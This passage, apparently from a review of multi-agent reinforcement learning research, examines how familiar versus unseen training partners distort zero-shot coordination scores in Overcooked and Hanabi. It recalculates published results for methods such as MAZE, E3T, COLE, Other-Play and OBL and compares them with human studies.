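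The gap can be negative because a familiar partner may be bad at the game. In Xue and colleagues' version of FCP, five of the 15 training partners were untrained networks. In Forced Coordination, FCP averaged 5 points with an untrained partner and 120 with MAZE's partner, which it had not trained with. Adding one of these untrained networks to a pool of competent, unfamiliar partners would therefore lower FCP's score.

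It helps to separate familiarity from skill. Let B(*q*) be the highest return that any agent could earn with partner *q*, and let the shortfall L(*q*) be the amount by which the ego agent misses it. Averaging over seen and unseen partners gives:

S − U = (average B for seen − average B for unseen) + (average L for unseen − average L for seen)

The first bracket measures how much more capable the seen partners are than the unseen ones. The second measures how much closer the ego agent comes to the best possible return with seen partners than with unseen ones, and practice should increase this difference.

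Suppose the best possible return with an early checkpoint is 40 and the ego agent earns 38, while the best possible return with an expert stranger is 200 and the ego agent earns 120. The gap is 38 − 120 = −82, which splits into −160 for skill (40 − 200) and +78 for familiarity (a shortfall of 80 with the stranger minus a shortfall of 2 with the checkpoint). The agent knows the checkpoint's habits very well, but the checkpoint is too weak for this to show in the raw score.

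The same problem affects positive gaps. Some of Teiletche and colleagues' scripted cooks only fetch onions and load the pot, and never serve a soup, so part of the fall in the Overcooked scores may come from these limits rather than from the cooks' unfamiliarity. Wang and colleagues reduce this problem by dividing each score by the return of an agent trained as a best response to that partner. In the invented example, the ego agent would then score 0.95 with the checkpoint and 0.60 with the expert, so the advantage of familiarity is visible again.

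### The comparison with testing a classifier on its training data

Scoring an agent with its practice partners is like testing an image classifier on its training images. Training has already fitted the system to those cases, so the score is weak evidence of how it will perform on new ones. Wang and colleagues likewise treat zero-shot coordination as a generalisation problem and recommend examining the gap between training and test performance.

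Unlike a training picture, a partner can learn too. A picture's label stays the same whatever the classifier answers, but two agents in self-play develop their code together, as if the labels changed to suit the classifier. An agent can also do worse on new cases, because a classifier that has only memorised its training pictures will do about as well as chance on new ones, while an agent in the signalling game is wrong every time with a stranger who uses the opposite code. The comparison with a classifier fits FCP better, because the partners in FCP are frozen while the ego agent learns.

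Setting aside test data at random before training, as researchers do for image classifiers, also works less well here. Pictures set aside this way make a fair test if future pictures will come from the same source. Partners set aside from a training population are unseen, but they come from the same process as the training partners, and the strangers an agent meets later may not.

Different image classifiers can be trained on the same images and tested on the same held-out set. But each zero-shot coordination method usually creates its own training partners, so if evaluators remove each agent's training partners from a shared test pool, the agents may be tested with different partners.

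## Published Overcooked scores with and without familiar partners

The papers on MAZE, COLE and E3T each report that their new method coordinates best in Overcooked, based partly on tests with other trained agents. In Xue and colleagues' tests of MAZE and Yan and colleagues' tests of E3T, some of those partners were trained with the new method itself. The tested agent had not trained with these particular partners, but they may still be more familiar to it than the others. Li and colleagues say they left each method's own model out of their tests of COLE.

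### How one partner changes MAZE's lead

Xue and colleagues tested MAZE in four kitchens where the two players have unequal roles. Asymmetric Advantages (AA) and Forced Coordination (FC) come from the original benchmark. AA-2 is a version of Asymmetric Advantages with longer distances, so it takes players longer to do the job that suits the other side. In H-CR, a version of Cramped Room, one player can fetch onions and fill pots but can't pick up a dish or serve.

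The four partners in each kitchen were an untrained network, representing a poor human player; a self-play agent, representing a moderate one; the MAZE-trained partner, representing a good one; and Carroll and colleagues' human proxy. The table shows the average reward over five seeds, where SP means self-play and PP means population play.

| Kitchen | Partner | SP | PP | TrajeDi | FCP | MEP | MAZE |
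|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-CR | Untrained | 3.8 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.4 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| H-CR | Self-play | 40.4 | 36.8 | 87.6 | 121.6 | 85.8 | 97.5 |
| H-CR | MAZE-trained | 100.0 | 143.7 | 153.8 | 140.4 | 129.8 | 183.7 |
| H-CR | Human proxy | 61.4 | 73.6 | 81.0 | 101.2 | 90.2 | 118.6 |
| AA | Untrained | 30.6 | 36.0 | 49.3 | 50.4 | 63.5 | 74.4 |
| AA | Self-play | 172.6 | 204.8 | 180.5 | 171.0 | 190.3 | 142.6 |
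| AA | MAZE-trained | 213.8 | 223.0 | 247.0 | 236.0 | 120.0 | 315.5 |
| AA | Human proxy | 38.5 | 43.9 | 50.2 | 38.4 | 92.0 | 112.0 |
| AA-2 | Untrained | 28.0 | 29.8 | 45.5 | 43.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 |
| AA-2 | Self-play | 52.4 | 79.6 | 100.8 | 121.2 | 108.0 | 130.6 |
| AA-2 | MAZE-trained | 132.6 | 152.8 | 170.5 | 156.0 | 124.6 | 381.4 |
| AA-2 | Human proxy | 39.4 | 33.8 | 48.0 | 55.8 | 79.0 | 111.5 |
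| FC | Untrained | 3.3 | 3.0 | 6.0 | 5.1 | 6.0 | 7.3 |
| FC | Self-play | 74.6 | 76.8 | 80.8 | 79.5 | 82.3 | 147.0 |
| FC | MAZE-trained | 96.5 | 92.6 | 115.6 | 119.8 | 95.2 | 164.0 |
| FC | Human proxy | 21.3 | 28.1 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 28.6 | 25.0 |

MAZE has the highest score in 12 of the 16 rows, including all four with the MAZE-trained partner. Its largest lead is in AA-2, where it scores 381.4 (about 19 soups) with that partner and the next best method scores 170.5. In the same kitchen, MAZE leads by only 9 points with the self-play partner and by 33 with the human proxy.

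Xue and colleagues ranked the six methods in each row and averaged the ranks. The right-hand column below shows the average ranks without the four rows for the MAZE-trained partner. Those averages are not in the paper.

| Method | Average rank, all partners | Average rank without the MAZE-trained partner |
|---|---|---|
| MAZE | 1.69 | 1.92 |
| MEP | 3.00 | 2.17 |
| TrajeDi | 3.19 | 3.50 |
| FCP | 3.25 | 3.33 |
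| PP | 4.50 | 4.58 |
| SP | 5.38 | 5.50 |

Without the MAZE-trained partner, MAZE still ranks first, but its lead over MEP shrinks from 1.31 ranks to 0.25, a total of three places over twelve rows. That partner had widened the lead mainly because MEP did badly with it, coming fifth or sixth in every kitchen. Excluding it improves MEP's average rank by 0.83 and worsens MAZE's by only 0.23.

Rewards show more clearly than ranks how much MAZE gained, because ranks leave out the size of a win. Over all 16 rows, MAZE averages 129.7 points, 41% more than the runner-up, FCP, at 92.1. Over the 12 rows without the MAZE-trained partner, MAZE averages 85.8, only 16% more than the new runner-up, MEP, at 74.2.

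The paper's significance tests show the same pattern. MAZE scored significantly higher than MEP in eight rows and significantly lower in one, with no clear difference in the other seven. Four of the eight higher scores were with the MAZE-trained partner.

With so few rows, a single one can also worsen MAZE's average rank considerably. MAZE came last with the self-play partner in AA, significantly behind all five competitors, and dropping that row as well would restore its lead over MEP to 0.64 ranks. MAZE is probably the better method in these kitchens, but the average ranks are too sensitive to the choice of partners to show by how much.

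### Division of labour or familiarity?

Xue and colleagues credit MAZE's results to its handling of unequal roles. A self-play agent has to learn both roles with one network, whereas MAZE trains a separate network for each player. Some of their evidence supports this. In 19 of the 20 combinations of competitor and kitchen, the competitor scored best with the MAZE-trained partner (the exception is MEP in AA), so that partner must play well. A stripped-down MAZE with one agent and one fixed partner also earned more reward during training than self-play or population play, in all four kitchens and in both layouts of a second game. In AA, self-play and population play did not catch up even with larger networks and almost three times as many generations of training.

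A capable partner should help every agent, though, and this one helped MAZE far more than its competitors. In AA-2, replacing the self-play partner with the MAZE-trained one raises the five competitors' scores by 55 points on average and MAZE's by 251. Specialisation could explain the difference, since an agent that does one job very well gains more from a partner that does the other job equally well. Familiarity could also explain it. Two runs of the same method may divide the work, time their handovers and choose their routes in similar ways that an agent trained with another method would not have encountered before.

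One variant of MAZE, which kept each agent with the same partner throughout training, earned 308.2 with the MAZE-trained partner in AA-2. That was far above every competitor, but the variant earned only 60.4 with the human proxy, below MEP's 79.0. An agent can therefore do extremely well with the MAZE-trained partner without being especially good with strangers. Another variant used TrajeDi's method for making partners diverse and earned 356.4 with the MAZE-trained partner, compared with 170.5 for TrajeDi itself. The advantage evidently comes from MAZE's overall design rather than its particular measure of diversity.

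Neither variant can separate the two explanations, because both use separate populations, as MAZE does, and so their agents have specialised roles and also resemble the test partner. A better test would use a partner trained by another method for only one role. If MAZE kept its large lead with that partner, specialisation would be the more likely cause.

The scores with the human proxy are the best evidence in the table that MAZE's advantage extends to partners its own method didn't produce, because the proxy comes from recordings of people. MAZE scored highest with it in three of the four kitchens, by 17 to 33 points. In Forced Coordination MAZE came fifth, but the differences there were not significant.

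### Same-method partners in the tests of E3T and COLE

In the five original kitchens, Yan and colleagues compared E3T with four other methods, including population-based training (PBT), which repeatedly replaces the weakest agent in a population with a mutated copy of the strongest. They trained five agents per method, normalised the rewards and published each method's average with partners from all five methods, including its own. The third column below is recalculated from their matrix.

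| Method | With other seeds of its own method | With the other four methods | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|
| E3T | 0.93 | 0.795 | 0.82 |
| MEP | 0.85 | 0.705 | 0.73 |
| FCP | 0.67 | 0.735 | 0.72 |
| PBT | 0.66 | 0.683 | 0.68 |
| SP | 0.59 | 0.683 | 0.67 |

E3T ranks first whether or not games with familiar partners are counted, but leaving them out reduces its lead over the runner-up from 0.09 to 0.06. Below it, FCP overtakes MEP, whose published average was raised much by games between MEP agents. FCP, self-play and PBT agents all scored slightly lower with partners trained by their own method than with partners trained by the others. For FCP, this is due to one kitchen, Counter Circuit, where FCP agents from different seeds scored 0.00 together. In three of the other four kitchens, they scored higher with each other than with the other methods' agents.

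The effect is larger in some individual kitchens. In Coordination Ring, E3T leads FCP by 0.81 to 0.77 when same-method games are counted, but the two tie at 0.77 when those games are excluded. In Forced Coordination, MEP agents scored a perfect 1.00 with other MEP agents but only 0.22 with FCP agents and 0.27 with self-play agents. Excluding the same-method games lowers MEP's average from 0.53 to 0.42.

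With human proxies, E3T averaged 114.1 points, MEP 89.7, FCP 71.7, PBT 66.8 and self-play 65.8. This is the same order as the published averages, so the recalculated order is not necessarily the correct one. E3T's first place does not depend on familiar partners, but these data are not enough to tell whether FCP or MEP should be second.

Test partners can also influence an agent through its designers. Yan and colleagues tried several values of ε, the share of random moves in E3T's training partner, and measured the reward with MEP and PBT agents and with the human proxy. In Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit they then used 0.3 for the matrix and 0.5 for the human proxy. The agents never practised with the test partners, so a definition of "seen" based on training partners would count those partners as unseen, even though the designers had seen which setting suited which kind of partner.

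Li and colleagues report that in COLE's test with expert partners, COLE played with the best models of self-play, PBT, FCP and MEP, while each of those played with COLE and the other three. The version of COLE they prefer beat the best competitor by 29 points in Counter Circuit, 16 in Forced Coordination, 7 in Coordination Ring and 3 in Cramped Room, and trailed by 1 in Asymmetric Advantages. They consider a four-point difference between two versions of COLE to be within the margin of error, and by that standard the three-point lead in Cramped Room is not meaningful either. They give no scores for individual pairs, so readers cannot recalculate the averages for a common set of partners.

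The published scores also fit the description poorly. Each soup is worth 20 points, so an average over N games must be a multiple of 20/N. All 40 of the competitors' scores are multiples of 1/6, which would fit 120 games, and all ten of COLE's are multiples of 0.08, which would fit 250. A total of 250 games can be divided equally among five partners but not among four. A fifth partner could have been COLE's own model or the other version of COLE, or the number of games could have varied between partners.

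Li and colleagues ran the comparison twice, once with each version of COLE, and MEP's average in Counter Circuit rose from 21 to 77. If COLE was the only one of MEP's four partners to change, MEP must have earned at least 221 points with the new version. The self-play agents that Gessler and colleagues trained averaged only 163 in that kitchen when paired with copies of themselves. Something else probably changed between the two runs, so it is safer not to treat COLE's expert scores as a reliable measure of how well it plays with agents trained by other methods.

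The version that never trained in self-play did well with the human proxy but had the lowest expert score of the five methods in Forced Coordination. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, a longer version of the COLE paper, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a one-minute game in which this version and a PBT agent blocked each other for about 11 seconds. The preferred version, which trained partly in self-play, did not have this problem. The researchers conclude that self-play helps an agent work with experts. An agent may also score higher with the expert partners if its habits are similar to theirs, and most of those partners came from self-play or learned from partners that did.

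In the longer paper's human study, 130 people each played with COLE and one randomly chosen competitor, without knowing which was which. COLE earned more than the competitors in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit, and about as much as PBT, FCP and MEP in Cramped Room. These results are better support for COLE than the expert table because people aren't in any method's training population.

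Coordination Ring was the exception. MEP had the lowest expert score there, 125 to COLE's 166, but did slightly better than COLE with people. Li and colleagues found that MEP always walked round the ring counterclockwise, so people quickly learned to fit in with it, which the trained experts apparently could not do. Leaving out an agent's own method doesn't fix this, because the remaining partners can still be less adaptable than people.

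### Copies, new seeds and other methods

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* avoids much of this confusion by reporting separate scores for copies, new seeds and other methods. The paper introduces State-Blocked Coordination (SBC), which penalizes partners during training for coming near certain game states. A partner that would normally take the shortest route to the pot has to find another way to do the job. The ego agent practises half the time with these partners and half the time with copies of itself, and receives no penalty.

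The paper compares SBC with six other methods, using ten seeds for each. IPPO is plain self-play, GAMMA draws practice partners from a generative model of partner behaviour, and CEC trains in self-play across many altered kitchens. The table shows the published scores averaged over Counter Circuit, Coordination Ring, Cramped Room and Forced Coordination.

| Method | With its own copy | With other seeds of the same method |
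|---|---|---|
| SBC | 257.3 | 225.0 |
| IPPO | 224.5 | 67.5 |
| E3T | 178.0 | 101.5 |
| CEC | 154.5 | 131.8 |
| FCP | 153.5 | 160.0 |
| GAMMA | 124.5 | 131.8 |
| MEP | 117.5 | 118.5 |

SBC leads on both measures, but when partners are no longer copies, IPPO falls from second place to last and FCP rises from fifth to second. FCP did slightly better with other seeds than with its own copy in all four kitchens, as one might expect of an agent that never trains with itself. The paper's "gap" column doesn't show this because it gives only the size of the difference, not its direction.

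These scores can also be used to calculate how many copies a test would need to change the ranking. In a full ten-by-ten matrix, a tenth of the entries are on the diagonal, where agents are paired with their own copies. Including those entries in the average would add 15.7 points to IPPO's score but leave IPPO last. E3T would overtake MEP if copies made up more than 22% of the partners, so one copy in a pool of four would be enough. IPPO would overtake FCP only if copies made up more than 57% of the pool.

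In Multi-Destination Spread, a different game, scores with copies are almost useless for predicting scores with unfamiliar partners. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and have to reach four different goals. There are 24 equally good ways to assign the agents to the goals. With their own copies, all six methods scored between 942 and 990, and SBC came fourth. With partners from other training seeds, SBC scored 957, while FCP, the next best, scored 236 and IPPO scored 77.

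To measure performance with partners from other methods, the paper averages scores only over pairs of different methods. SBC had the highest average in both games, so it keeps its advantage when same-method partners are excluded. In Overcooked, most of the earlier methods scored much lower with other methods' agents than with new seeds of their own. SBC's scores stayed high, and it often scored higher with another method's agents than those agents did with one another.

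SBC had some help from tuning, because the researchers chose its penalty strength and number of blocked states separately for each kitchen, using an ablation study that measured cross-play. They ran E3T with ε = 0.3 in every kitchen, although Yan and colleagues had found that 0 worked best in Forced Coordination. The margins over E3T in particular may therefore be too large.

A larger problem may be that the ranking of E3T and FCP in Counter Circuit reverses between two papers. In Yan and colleagues' matrix in the E3T paper, E3T agents from different seeds had the highest score of any pairing, and FCP agents from different seeds had the lowest. In the state-blocking paper, FCP scored 107 points and E3T scored 38. ε was 0.3 in both papers, so it cannot explain the reversal.

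Yan and colleagues obtained their FCP and MEP models from Yang Li, COLE's first author, whereas the state-blocking researchers trained all their baselines, including FCP, on a shared code base. Differences in code, network design or length of training evidently affect the scores here more than any of the adjustments for familiar partners calculated above. A score from one paper therefore can't be assumed to hold for another paper's agent just because both were trained with the same method.

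### Familiarity outside Overcooked

An agent can know its partner's policy exactly without having trained with that partner. In *On-the-fly Strategy Adaptation for ad-hoc Agent Coordination*, Zand, Parker-Holder and Roberts (2022) gave an agent a library of finished policies and had it work out during play which one its partner was using. On each turn, the agent guesses what only the partner can see and uses that guess to estimate the partner's policy. It then settles on the policy it has guessed most often and plays the best response to it. In the experiments, the researchers assumed that the best response to a policy is the policy itself, so the agent in effect adopts its partner's policy.

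They tried this in a version of volleyball in which two players cooperate to keep the ball in the air. The library contained a scripted bot, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and one trained by a genetic algorithm. The two trained policies made about 27 and 32 passes with copies of themselves but only 13 to 15 with each other. An adapting agent that started with the wrong one of these two reached 26 passes with the reinforcement-learning partner and 32 with the genetic one. Across all six mismatched pairs, adaptation raised the average from 20.0 passes to 27.9, about the same as the 27.8 that the three policies averaged with copies of themselves.

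Every partner in this experiment came from the agent's own library. The agent had never practised with them, so they were unseen in the sense of not being used in training, but it held an exact copy of each one. The result shows that the agent can quickly recognise a partner it already has a copy of, but it is weak evidence of how the agent would do with a partner outside the library. Such partners could be difficult because, to save time, Zand and colleagues delete any policy that would almost never have made a move the partner has just made. An outside partner's moves could eventually eliminate every policy in the library, including the one that most resembles that partner.

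Agents can also come to depend on a familiar partner's effort. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) studies tasks in which players share a reward but each is penalized for its own effort. Self-play often ends with one player doing most of the work and the other contributing little. In the paper's simplest example, both players receive the full reward if at least one contributes. Suppose each training run teaches one player, chosen at random, to contribute and the other to wait. Players who trained together always earn the reward, but players paired from separate runs both wait in a quarter of cases and earn nothing.

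Their remedy is to train each agent as though its partner might behave worse than it actually does. The agent maximises

min over *p* of [ U(*x*, *p*) + KL(*p*, *y*) / τ ]

Here *x* is the agent's strategy, *y* is the partner's actual strategy and *p* is an imagined alternative. U is the agent's expected reward minus its costs, and KL measures how far the alternative departs from the partner's actual strategy. A larger τ allows for bigger departures, which makes the agent more cautious. A free-rider stands to lose the most if its partner stops working, so caution leads it to do its share. Qu and colleagues prove that in symmetric two-player games, enough caution rules out any equilibrium with more than a chosen amount of free-riding.

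They report that their algorithm, SRPO, coordinates more reliably than IPPO with "heterogeneous and unseen partners". That description could cover SRPO agents from another run as well as agents trained by IPPO. If SRPO teaches every agent to do its share of the work, then two SRPO agents from different runs should coordinate well for that reason alone. An average over both kinds of partner would not show how much of SRPO's advantage remains when the partner still expects someone else to do the work.

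## Are independently trained agents of the same method a fair test?

Copies of the agent under test are easy to exclude as test partners because they aren't strangers to it. Agents from a separate training run of the same method are harder to exclude, because they have never trained with the agent under test and, under one influential definition of zero-shot coordination, are exactly the partners it should be able to handle. Critics reply that these partners have too much in common with the agent. Most of the evidence on both sides comes from Hanabi.

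### Why a shared method can be part of the problem

Under the definition that Hu and colleagues use, designers agree on a training method and then work separately, so an agent from another run of that method is the kind of stranger they are preparing for. Hu and colleagues explicitly assume that this stranger was also built to cooperate with strangers. Their agents need to coordinate only with such partners, whereas research on "ad hoc teamwork" aims for agents that can fit into any team.

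The lever game shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose the partners are self-play agents, each of which has settled on one of the nine full-value levers. An agent that picks among those nine at random will sometimes match its partner, but an agent that picks the 0.9 lever will earn nothing, because no self-play agent chooses it. The agent that picks the 0.9 lever would therefore score lower than the one that picks at random, even though the 0.9 lever is the sensible choice with a stranger.

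*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* uses this example to separate the two problems. It also compares the setup to people coordinating without talking, with separate training representing their separate thinking and the algorithm the designers agree on representing the general approach they share.

Other-Play is Hu and colleagues' own proposal for what the designers should agree on. The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Other-Play shuffles them separately for each player in every training game. An agent can no longer rely on a code such as "a red hint means play your fifth card", because its partner may see that hint as blue. In symbols, the method looks for the policy π that maximises

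E J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where π₁ and π₂ are the two players' parts of the policy, φ is a random relabelling that leaves the game unchanged, and J is the expected return. Hu and colleagues argue that a designer whose counterpart uses Other-Play can do no better than to use it as well. That is a claim about two Other-Play agents meeting each other, and the way to test it is to let separately trained Other-Play agents play together.

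### What a cheap proxy can establish

Hu and colleagues want agents that can play with people, but people are expensive to recruit, so they also use cross-play within a method as "a cheap proxy" for its potential with human players. They reason that if agents from separate runs of a method fail with one another, they are unlikely to succeed with agents from a different process, let alone with humans.

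A researcher can use a low cross-play score to reject a method without recruiting anyone, but a high score only keeps the method under consideration. Hu and colleagues call high cross-play a necessary condition for playing well with people, and Chirra and colleagues add that it is not sufficient. For example, if a team fixed the random seed, every run would produce the same agent. The cross-play score would then equal the self-play score, but the agent would be no better with other partners.

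A low cross-play score may rule out only one way of training agents, not the idea behind the method. Hu and colleagues tried k-level reasoning, in which each level of agent learns to play with the level below, and gave up on it because its cross-play in Hanabi was poor. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) then trained all the levels at the same time and got competitive results, including with a bot that resembles human players.

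"Necessary" is also a little too strong, and Hu and colleagues' own word, "unlikely", describes the evidence better. Two agents that each wait for the other to act would stand still together, even though either would do well with a partner who takes the lead. Similarly, the FCP agents in the E3T paper scored zero together in Counter Circuit but did well overall with other methods' agents.

The researchers also checked the proxy against people. Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an Other-Play bot and one with a leading self-play bot, without knowing how either had been trained. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot, and lost all three lives in 45% of games with the first and 85% with the second. When games were paired by deck, the Other-Play game scored higher in 15 pairs, tied in two and scored lower in three.

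So the proxy ranked the two bots correctly but understated the gap between them. The self-play bot averaged 20.99 points with agents from other seeds, and agents trained like the Other-Play bot averaged 22.07 with one another. That gap is about one point, whereas the gap with people was 6.6 points. The two cross-play averages are not strictly comparable, because the Other-Play agents also differed in network design. A comparison of two bots also cannot show that the proxy would rank a larger set of methods correctly.

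### How an agreed method can hide a convention

*A New Formalism* tests the designers' definition by asking which method would do best under it. Each designer receives the same game with the labels scrambled, trains with the agreed method and sends one agent to play. The paper proves that Other-Play is not always the best method here, and a small game shows why.

Two players each choose between two levers, twice. They gain 1 point if their choices match and lose 1 if they don't, and each sees the other's choice after the first round. The levers have no labels, so the first choice has to be random. If the players match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or both switching. Either plan averages 0.5 points in total, because the first round averages 0 and the second averages 1 after a match and 0 after a mismatch, which are equally likely. Both plans score the same under Other-Play,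 and separate runs learn different ones. When a repeater plays with a switcher, every match in the first round is followed by a mismatch in the second, and the average is −0.5. If the runs split evenly between the plans, the average over all pairs is 0.

The paper fixes this with a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several policies, up to 32 in the experiments, and uses a neural network with random weights to turn each record of their games into a number. The designer keeps the policy with the highest average. Because all the designers use the same random network, they nearly always choose the same plan, and cross-play scores rise close to the best possible. The researchers prove that an idealised version of this method is optimal under the designers' definition.

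They regard this success as a problem with the definition, because the random network is a set of arbitrary preferences that the designers must share beforehand, and zero-shot coordination was supposed to work without that. A designer who used a different random network would often keep the other plan. If every run in an experiment used the same code, the same-algorithm score would be excellent and the experiment would never reveal this problem.

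The paper therefore proposes a stricter definition, under which designers may share high-level ideas for a learning method but no random seeds, parameters or code. The researchers admit that the line between an idea and an implementation detail is vague. But agents that differ only in their seed do not meet the stricter definition, because they share parameters and code.

### Does it matter who writes the code?

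Wolski and colleagues applied the stricter definition in the Other-Play study described earlier. They imitated separate teams by changing details that earlier work had shown to matter, and found almost no difference between partners from the same implementation and partners from different ones.

The researchers built Other-Play on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and first tried three kinds of network and two strengths of the bonus for varied actions. They then varied, among other things, the number of layers, the starting weights, the learning rate schedule and the discount factor. They dropped any implementation that averaged less than 5 points when playing with copies of itself, since two incompetent agents would score badly together whether or not their conventions matched. All the remaining implementations used networks with memory.

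The filter makes the result easier to interpret but narrower, since the result now covers only whether competent implementations are compatible. A designer whose agent must work with another firm's also faces the risk that the firm built its agent badly, and half of these plausible-looking variants were too weak to keep. The filter may also have removed the most unusual implementations, leaving a set more alike than independent teams would produce.

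Eight seeds per implementation is not many either. In one of the retained implementations, three of the eight agents were clearly weaker than the rest. If every agent plays every other, 18 of the 28 pairs include at least one of those three, so a few bad runs can strongly affect the average. When estimating their margins of error, Wolski and colleagues avoid this by using each seed in only one pairing per implementation. The 95% interval runs from 4.61 to 5.17 for partners from the same implementation and from 4.75 to 4.94 for partners from different ones. By a rough calculation, the true difference between the two could still be about a third of a point.

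That would be small compared with the loss Other-Play agents already show when paired with agents from other seeds. In one version of Yokai, they average 6.6 points with themselves and 4.8 with other seeds, according to figures that Chirra and colleagues reproduce. The study doesn't cover partners built with a different method. It also doesn't cover methods based on Q-learning, the other main family of algorithms in this field, and the researchers name Off-Belief Learning (OBL) as an open case.

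### When the partner's designer chose another method

Lucas and Allen collected the best-known evidence on that last point. They tested 128 two-player Hanabi agents from nine algorithms, running 2,500 games for each pairing, almost 41 million in all. They trained 24 of the agents with their new method, Any-Play, and got the other 104 from earlier researchers.

Any-Play trains two agents together. At the start of each game, one of them receives a secret number, and the other has to infer it from the way its partner plays. The training reward is

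R = R(game) + λ log q(z)

where z is the secret number, q(z) is the probability that the guessing agent gives to the right answer, and λ sets how much the guess counts. To make the number easy to guess, the first agent has to develop a recognisable style of play for each value. The guessing agent thereby gets practice with many styles, and it alone takes part in the tests.

The table gives average scores out of 25. IQL, VDN and SAD are self-play methods. AUX marks an extra training task in which the agent predicts whether its own cards are playable.

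| Method | With its own copy | Same method, other agents | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 23.8 | 11.9 | 11.1 |
| VDN | 23.8 | 8.1 | 9.2 |
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| SAD + AUX | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| SAD + Other-Play | 23.9 | 15.3 | 12.2 |
| SAD + AUX + Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| OBL | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |
| SAD + Any-Play | 21.6 | 13.5 | 10.3 |
| SAD + AUX + Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |

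OBL scores highest with independently trained agents of the same method and lowest with agents from other methods. Every OBL run arrives at the same policy, so the agents are ideal partners for one another. As Lucas and Allen point out, nothing guarantees that this policy works with other partners, and agents trained in other ways are unlikely to have found it. SAD + AUX + Any-Play scores 1.7 points lower than OBL when paired with its own copy and 3.8 points lower with independently trained agents of the same method, but 9 points higher with agents from other methods.

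Adding Other-Play to SAD + AUX raised the same-method score from 17.7 to 22.1 but left the score with other methods at 13.1. This less conspicuous comparison may be more worrying for the proxy, because the agents improved only with partners trained by the same method. Other-Play doesn't always have this effect, since adding it to plain SAD raised both scores.

Lucas and Allen report a correlation of only 0.24 between the same-method and other-method scores across the nine methods. The correlation is this low almost entirely because of OBL. Recalculated from the table without OBL, it is 0.95. A line fitted to the other eight methods would predict about 15 points for OBL with other methods, ten more than it got.

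Eight of the methods are closely related. All use Q-learning, and most build on SAD. Within such a family, same-method cross-play is a very good guide to how well a method performs with the others. It was a poor guide for the ninth method, which reaches agreement in a different way. This matters because researchers most need a reliable score when somebody proposes a new kind of method. Nine methods are also too few to show how often this kind of failure happens.

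OBL's 5.2 comes from one pool with its own biases, so it shouldn't be taken as a fixed property of the method either. In a later experiment with a different pool, which included rule-based programs, slightly different OBL agents averaged between 12.5 and 14.8.

Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, found the same weakness and asked how quickly practice would cure it. Their OBL agents did well with other OBL agents and poorly with IQL and VDN agents. The researchers then let agents go on learning with a fixed partner and measured what they call adaptation regret:

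regret = T × C* − (sum of the scores in T games)

C* is the best possible score, here 25, so regret is the number of points lost while adapting. OBL needed millions of games to adapt to its new partners. IQL, which has no special provision for strangers, adapted faster at first, but OBL eventually overtook it. One of the five partners in the main comparison was itself an OBL agent, which the researchers acknowledge helped OBL's final score. With two of the three sets of partners, OBL started well behind the other methods and was still behind after 20,000 games.

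Nekoei and colleagues object that the field has narrowed its original goal from playing with any competent partner to playing with agents trained by the same algorithm. But they concede that good self-play policies and policies suited to coordination can have so little in common that no single agent could do well with every expert. A low score with partners trained by other methods may then reflect the partners as much as the agent, as it does in the lever game.

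### What happened when people played

Both camps in this dispute use scores between agents to predict how well an agent will work with a human partner. In an article by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, Allen says that the usual measures "can be misleading and artificially boost the apparent performance of some algorithms". He and Lucas consider an agent's scores with agents trained by other methods the best available predictor of its teamwork with people. According to the same article, the link to human preferences was still a hypothesis.

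The hypothesis grew out of an experiment at the laboratory. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) had 29 people play three games with Other-Play and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The researchers chose Other-Play because of its record cross-play scores and expected people to prefer it. Scores with the two agents did not differ significantly, but people clearly preferred SmartBot on nearly every question, including those about trust and about understanding their partner's intentions.

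A table of earlier results in the same paper shows a similar pattern. Intentional AI, another rule-based program, averaged 13.8 points in cross-play and 15.0 with people, while Other-Play averaged 22.5 and 15.8. Other-Play's lead was almost nine points in cross-play but less than one with people. The experiments behind these figures used different partners and conditions, so the comparison is rough.

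Four years later much of the same team put Allen's hypothesis to the test. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, recruited 241 people, each of whom played four games with one Hanabi agent and four with another. The researchers treated the first game with each as practice. Participants then answered questions about trust, predictability and mutual understanding, which the researchers added up into a teamwork rating. The five learned agents compare as follows:

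| Agent | With its own copy | Same method | Other methods | Teamwork rating from people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 23.9 | 23.0 | 16.4 | Low |
| Any-Play | 23.1 | 22.0 | 16.1 | Low |
| OBL, level 1 | 21.3 | 21.2 | 12.5 | Among the highest |
| OBL, level 2 | 23.4 | 23.3 | 14.8 | Among the highest |
| OBL, level 4 | 24.2 | 23.9 | 13.5 | Among the highest |

A higher level means that the agent assumes a more sophisticated partner. The two agents that did best with other methods got low ratings, while people liked OBL, the method that had failed badly in the Any-Play pool. Excluding a bot that plays at random, the teamwork rating had a correlation of 0.047 with the other-method score, which is not significant, and 0.234 with the same-method score.

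This is some evidence against Lucas and Allen's position, but only weak evidence for the opposite one. The 0.234 correlation covers only the five agents in the table, because rule-based programs have no separate training runs to pair. Three of the five are versions of OBL, so the correlation may mostly reflect that people liked OBL, for whatever reason. Hundreds of ratings make the result statistically significant, but they don't add methods to the comparison. The other correlation also includes two rule-based bots, so the two figures cover different sets of agents.

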